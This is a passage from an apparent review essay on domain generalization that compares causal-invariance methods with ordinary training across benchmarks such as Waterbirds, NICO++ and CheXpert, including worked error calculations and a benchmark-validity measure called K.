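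Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory. Its guarantee for causal features assumes that the data include every direct cause of the label, and it covers the worst case over arbitrarily large changes to the features. They doubt that ordinary datasets include all those causes or require a worst-case guarantee, and they put the burden on proponents of causal methods to find real benchmarks where those methods succeed.

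They also offer a partial explanation for why using all the features works. They argue that if the domains are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all of them. In general, this holds only if the weights depend on the features alone. The selection diagram is then S → X → Y, which passes the transfer test, so there is no reason to drop any features. The training and test sets of Waterbirds are also close to being reweightings of each other, but the weights depend on the label and the background together, so the best answer for a half-hidden bird changes between the two sets.

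The study therefore tests whether the direct causes are the best inputs. This is a cruder rule than the transfer test from selection diagrams, which looks for inputs that separate the label from S. The transfer test can accept a stable effect of the label and reject an incomplete set of causes. Nastl and Hardt drew no selection nodes, so nobody knows which features it would have kept.

### Why invariant predictors can lose

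*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training so often wins: the available domains usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and even a correct set of invariant features may predict weakly in the target domain.

There is good evidence for the first reason. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that many methods learn representations that are invariant across the training domains, but that the invariance doesn't extend to unseen domains. The features that Nastl and Hardt chose by hand had a similar problem. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined that study's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains, focusing on the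 three tasks where using all the features had the largest advantage. The relation had changed the most for many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and had hardly changed for many non-causal features.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or some common causes were unrecorded. An incomplete list of causes could have the same effect. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) show that a model based on only some of the causes can look stable across the training domains and still fail when one of the missing causes shifts. The hospital mortality task has five causal features out of 7,491, so missing causes seem likely there.

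This defends the theory, but it is still hard to apply. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner but still picked features whose relation to the label changed. Someone drawing a selection diagram for the same data could easily make the same mistakes.

The second reason, weak prediction, depends on the size of the shift. Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

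y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of the other features, and s sets how r relates to the label. In training s was 1. When it stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features won, and when it became −1, the model with x alone won.

We can also work out where the advantage changes hands. Suppose that the features are independent, each with variance 1, and that the noise also has variance 1. Write B for the sum of the squared coefficients in b. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors are

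- all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B
- x alone: 1 + s²B

The two models perform equally well at s = ½, and below that the model that uses x alone is better. Ignoring the unstable link therefore helps only when the link loses more than half its strength. On a benchmark with a milder shift, the model that uses everything will do better.

### Accuracy on the line

On the usual benchmarks, researchers have mostly found that models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in new ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many models and found a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on the satellite and camera-trap images in WILDS. If shortcuts did much harm on these benchmarks, some models would gain accuracy in the training domains by using them and lose accuracy in new ones, so some people took the correlation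 as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

The line can also appear because the shift is too mild to make the shortcut harmful. Suppose a bird's shape gives the right answer for 80% of photographs everywhere, while the background gives the right answer for 95% in training. Models differ in how often they follow the background instead of the shape.

| Share of photographs where the model follows the background | Training domain | New domain where the background is right 85% of the time | New domain where it is right 50% of the time |
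|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 87.5% | 82.5% | 65% |
| All | 95% | 85% | 50% |

When the background is still right 85% of the time, the models that rely on it most have the highest accuracy in both domains, even though they lose the most accuracy in moving between them. On a benchmark with this shift, a method that removes the shortcut ranks last, however well it works. The ranking reverses only when the background is right less than 80% of the time.

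Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this into a criterion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift doesn't hurt the performance of models that rely on spurious features, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose that reliance. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives a similar condition, that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new domain or become sufficiently weak relative to noise.

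Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited have accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using benchmarks that don't have this pattern. They also warn against averaging over datasets, since an average can hide the few that test the right thing, as it can with IRM's result on Colored MNIST. To build better benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions that change a correlation sharply, such as a pandemic.

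A positive correlation can also come from pooling different kinds of test example. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use an optimisation method, OODSelect, to search a test set for examples on which the models that did better in the training domains do worse. The subsets they found in widely used benchmarks sometimes contained more than half of the test set. Subsets that large are hard to dismiss, though finding a few such examples would prove little, because a search for them will tend to find some.

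*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also criticizes the standard test for starting from a network pretrained on labelled images and for using a single test domain. It proposes using several test domains and either pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all.

The argument about misspecified benchmarks explains why DomainBed couldn't have shown much benefit from removing shortcuts, even if there was one. It doesn't show that causal methods would win on better benchmarks. A sceptic can also reply that mild shifts occur in practice. If the shortcut stays useful with most new hospitals and cameras, ordinary training is the right choice for most of them, and the benchmarks measure what people need to know. That reply is weaker in medicine, where a good average can hide failures such as poor detection of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube.

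### How many target labels does causal knowledge save?

The disagreement so far is about cases with no labels from the new domain. Often a few are available, and Kostin and colleagues ask what causal knowledge adds to them. In their example, the task is to predict skin cancer in a new group of patients from the disease's causes and symptoms. The causal graph is known, but not whether the mechanism behind one symptom differs between the source group and the new one. This leaves two candidate predictors, one that uses only the causes and another that also uses that symptom. Both can be trained on the plentiful source data, and the few labels from the new group can then be used to choose between them.

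Whether the choice is possible depends on the margin, which is how much higher a candidate's error in the target domain is than the best candidate's. For linear regression, causal knowledge helps if every other candidate's margin is larger than roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of target labels)

The result also requires enough source data to train the candidates well, and inputs that don't differ too much between the domains. It has a matching lower bound on the margin, below which no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited source data.

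With eight candidates and 100 target labels, the threshold is ln(8)/100, or about 0.021. If the label has variance 1, the squared errors have to differ by about 2% of that variance. With 20 labels, the threshold rises to 0.10. These figures omit the theorem's constants, which could be large, so they show how the threshold scales, not how many labels a real project would need.

The selection method also affects how many labels are needed. If we pick the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels, the margin may shrink only with the square root of the number of labels. Ignoring constants again, eight candidates and a margin of 0.05 would then require about 830 labels, compared with about 42 for Kostin and colleagues' method. Their method needs fewer because it combines candidates and repeatedly discards those that are clearly worse.

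When the margins are large enough, causal knowledge can considerably reduce the number of target labels needed. Suppose there are 50 features and we want to get within 0.05 of the lowest possible error. Regression on target labels alone needs a number of labels proportional to 50/0.05 = 1,000. With causal knowledge, the number is proportional to 50 in favourable cases.

Kostin and colleagues also show that in linear causal models, larger changes to the mechanisms produce larger margins. This fits the other evidence, because causal knowledge helps most under large shifts, and most benchmarks with accuracy on the line don't contain shifts that harm models relying on a shortcut. However, the theory applies to regression on recorded features, not directly to a network that has to learn its features from pixels.

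### When benchmarks disagree about methods

If the value of a method depends on the shift, benchmarks with different shifts should favour different methods, and they do. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues introduced SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. They split a prediction into three factors, much like the shape, background and class factors in the Waterbirds calculation:

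P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

Here "core" stands for the core features and a for the other attributes, such as the background. The first factor is assumed to stay the same. The framework then has four basic types of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** the attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of the attribute are much rarer in training.
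- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some values of the attribute never occur in training.

Without recorded attributes, existing methods improved worst-group accuracy only on datasets dominated by spurious correlation or class imbalance, not on the other two types of dataset. Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to come with lower scores on other measures, such as worst-class precision.

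In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the published SubpopBench scores across datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in settings such as grass, water and dim light. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by a similar amount on both, so the disagreement didn't arise because one benchmark was so easy that all methods scored alike. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the WILDS datasets.

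They propose three tests for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that measure something similar.

The third test needs a measure of similarity, and for this Bell and colleagues define a number K. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with each group weighted by the inverse of its size, then compare them on the worst test group:

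K = log [ P(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | images, ordinary model) ]

If the reweighted model gives an image's correct label a probability of 80% and the ordinary model gives it 20%, K for that image is ln 4 ≈ 1.4. A high K means that the spurious correlation causes much of the task's difficulty, while a K near zero means that the difficulty comes from something else. K fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds and rose when they added noise to the birds.

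| Benchmark | K | Best method in tests by Bell and colleagues | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | Last-layer retraining | 87.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | Class-balanced loss | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA | 87.0% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | Focal loss | 37.8% |

LISA is the best method on Waterbirds here, while last-layer retraining is best in the published scores, so small differences at the top of a ranking don't mean much. The negative value for NICO++ means reweighting made performance on the worst group slightly worse.

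Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert do reasonably well on all three tests. ImageNetBG, a benchmark of objects on altered backgrounds, fails all three. Ordinary training was almost equally accurate across its groups. MultiNLI, a language benchmark, passes the first two tests and fails the third.

Bell and colleagues suggest computing a new dataset's K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K and using the method that did best there. In their trial, this gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, compared with choosing the method with the highest average over many benchmarks. Most of the gains were small, such as 87.4% against 87.2% on CelebA. The largest failure was on MetaShift, where the method chosen this way scored 72.3%, while simple resampling reached 80.0%. But the closest valid benchmark wasn't very similar to MetaShift, with a K of 0.80 against MetaShift's 0.18.

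### Does the selection diagram explain the disagreement?

A selection diagram explains part of the contrast between Waterbirds and NICO++. In Waterbirds, S points only into the background and all four groups occur in training, so last-layer retraining on balanced groups works. In NICO++, some groups have no training images, and dim light changes how the object itself looks. On the reading used here, S would therefore also point into the image, which rebalancing can't correct.

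Groups missing from the training data matter at least as much, and the arrows don't show them. The diagram for Waterbirds is the same at 95% and 100% correlation, but last-layer retraining works only at 95%. To predict which method will perform best, we also need to know which combinations the training data contain, how strong the correlation is and how hard the core feature is to learn. K reflects the last two directly, without causal assumptions.

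CheXpert is a useful test because it has almost the same K as Waterbirds but would have a quite different diagram. Its groups are defined by patients' race and sex, which could be linked to the label through prevalence, presentation or annotation. If the diagram determined which method works, K should be a poor guide here. The benchmark closest to CheXpert in K was Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Reweighting, the best method on Citybirds, scored 74.0% on CheXpert, against 71.8% for group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks. This is only one case, but it supports using K to choose a method.

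One weakness of K as an explanation is that it is defined by how much reweighting helps, so it should be expected to predict where reweighting and similar methods do well. Computing K also requires a record of the cue and labelled examples from the worst group, so it can't be computed for a hospital that has supplied no data. A diagram can still be drawn for that hospital and may be right. On present evidence, K is the better-tested guide to which benchmarks will agree, while a diagram is more useful for predicting the effects of a shift that nobody has measured yet.

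Nobody appears to have run the comparison that would settle the matter. Before seeing any results, people who know each dataset would draw its selection diagram and name the method the diagram favours. Researchers would then tune all the methods equally on all the datasets and check whether the methods rank similarly on benchmarks with similar diagrams, and whether the diagrams add any information once K is known. *OoD Bench* (2022) comes fairly close, since it separates datasets where the new domains mainly bring unfamiliar features from those, like Colored MNIST, where a correlation changes. But its two types of shift are far coarser than a diagram, which also distinguishes a change in the scanner from a change in how doctors label the scans.
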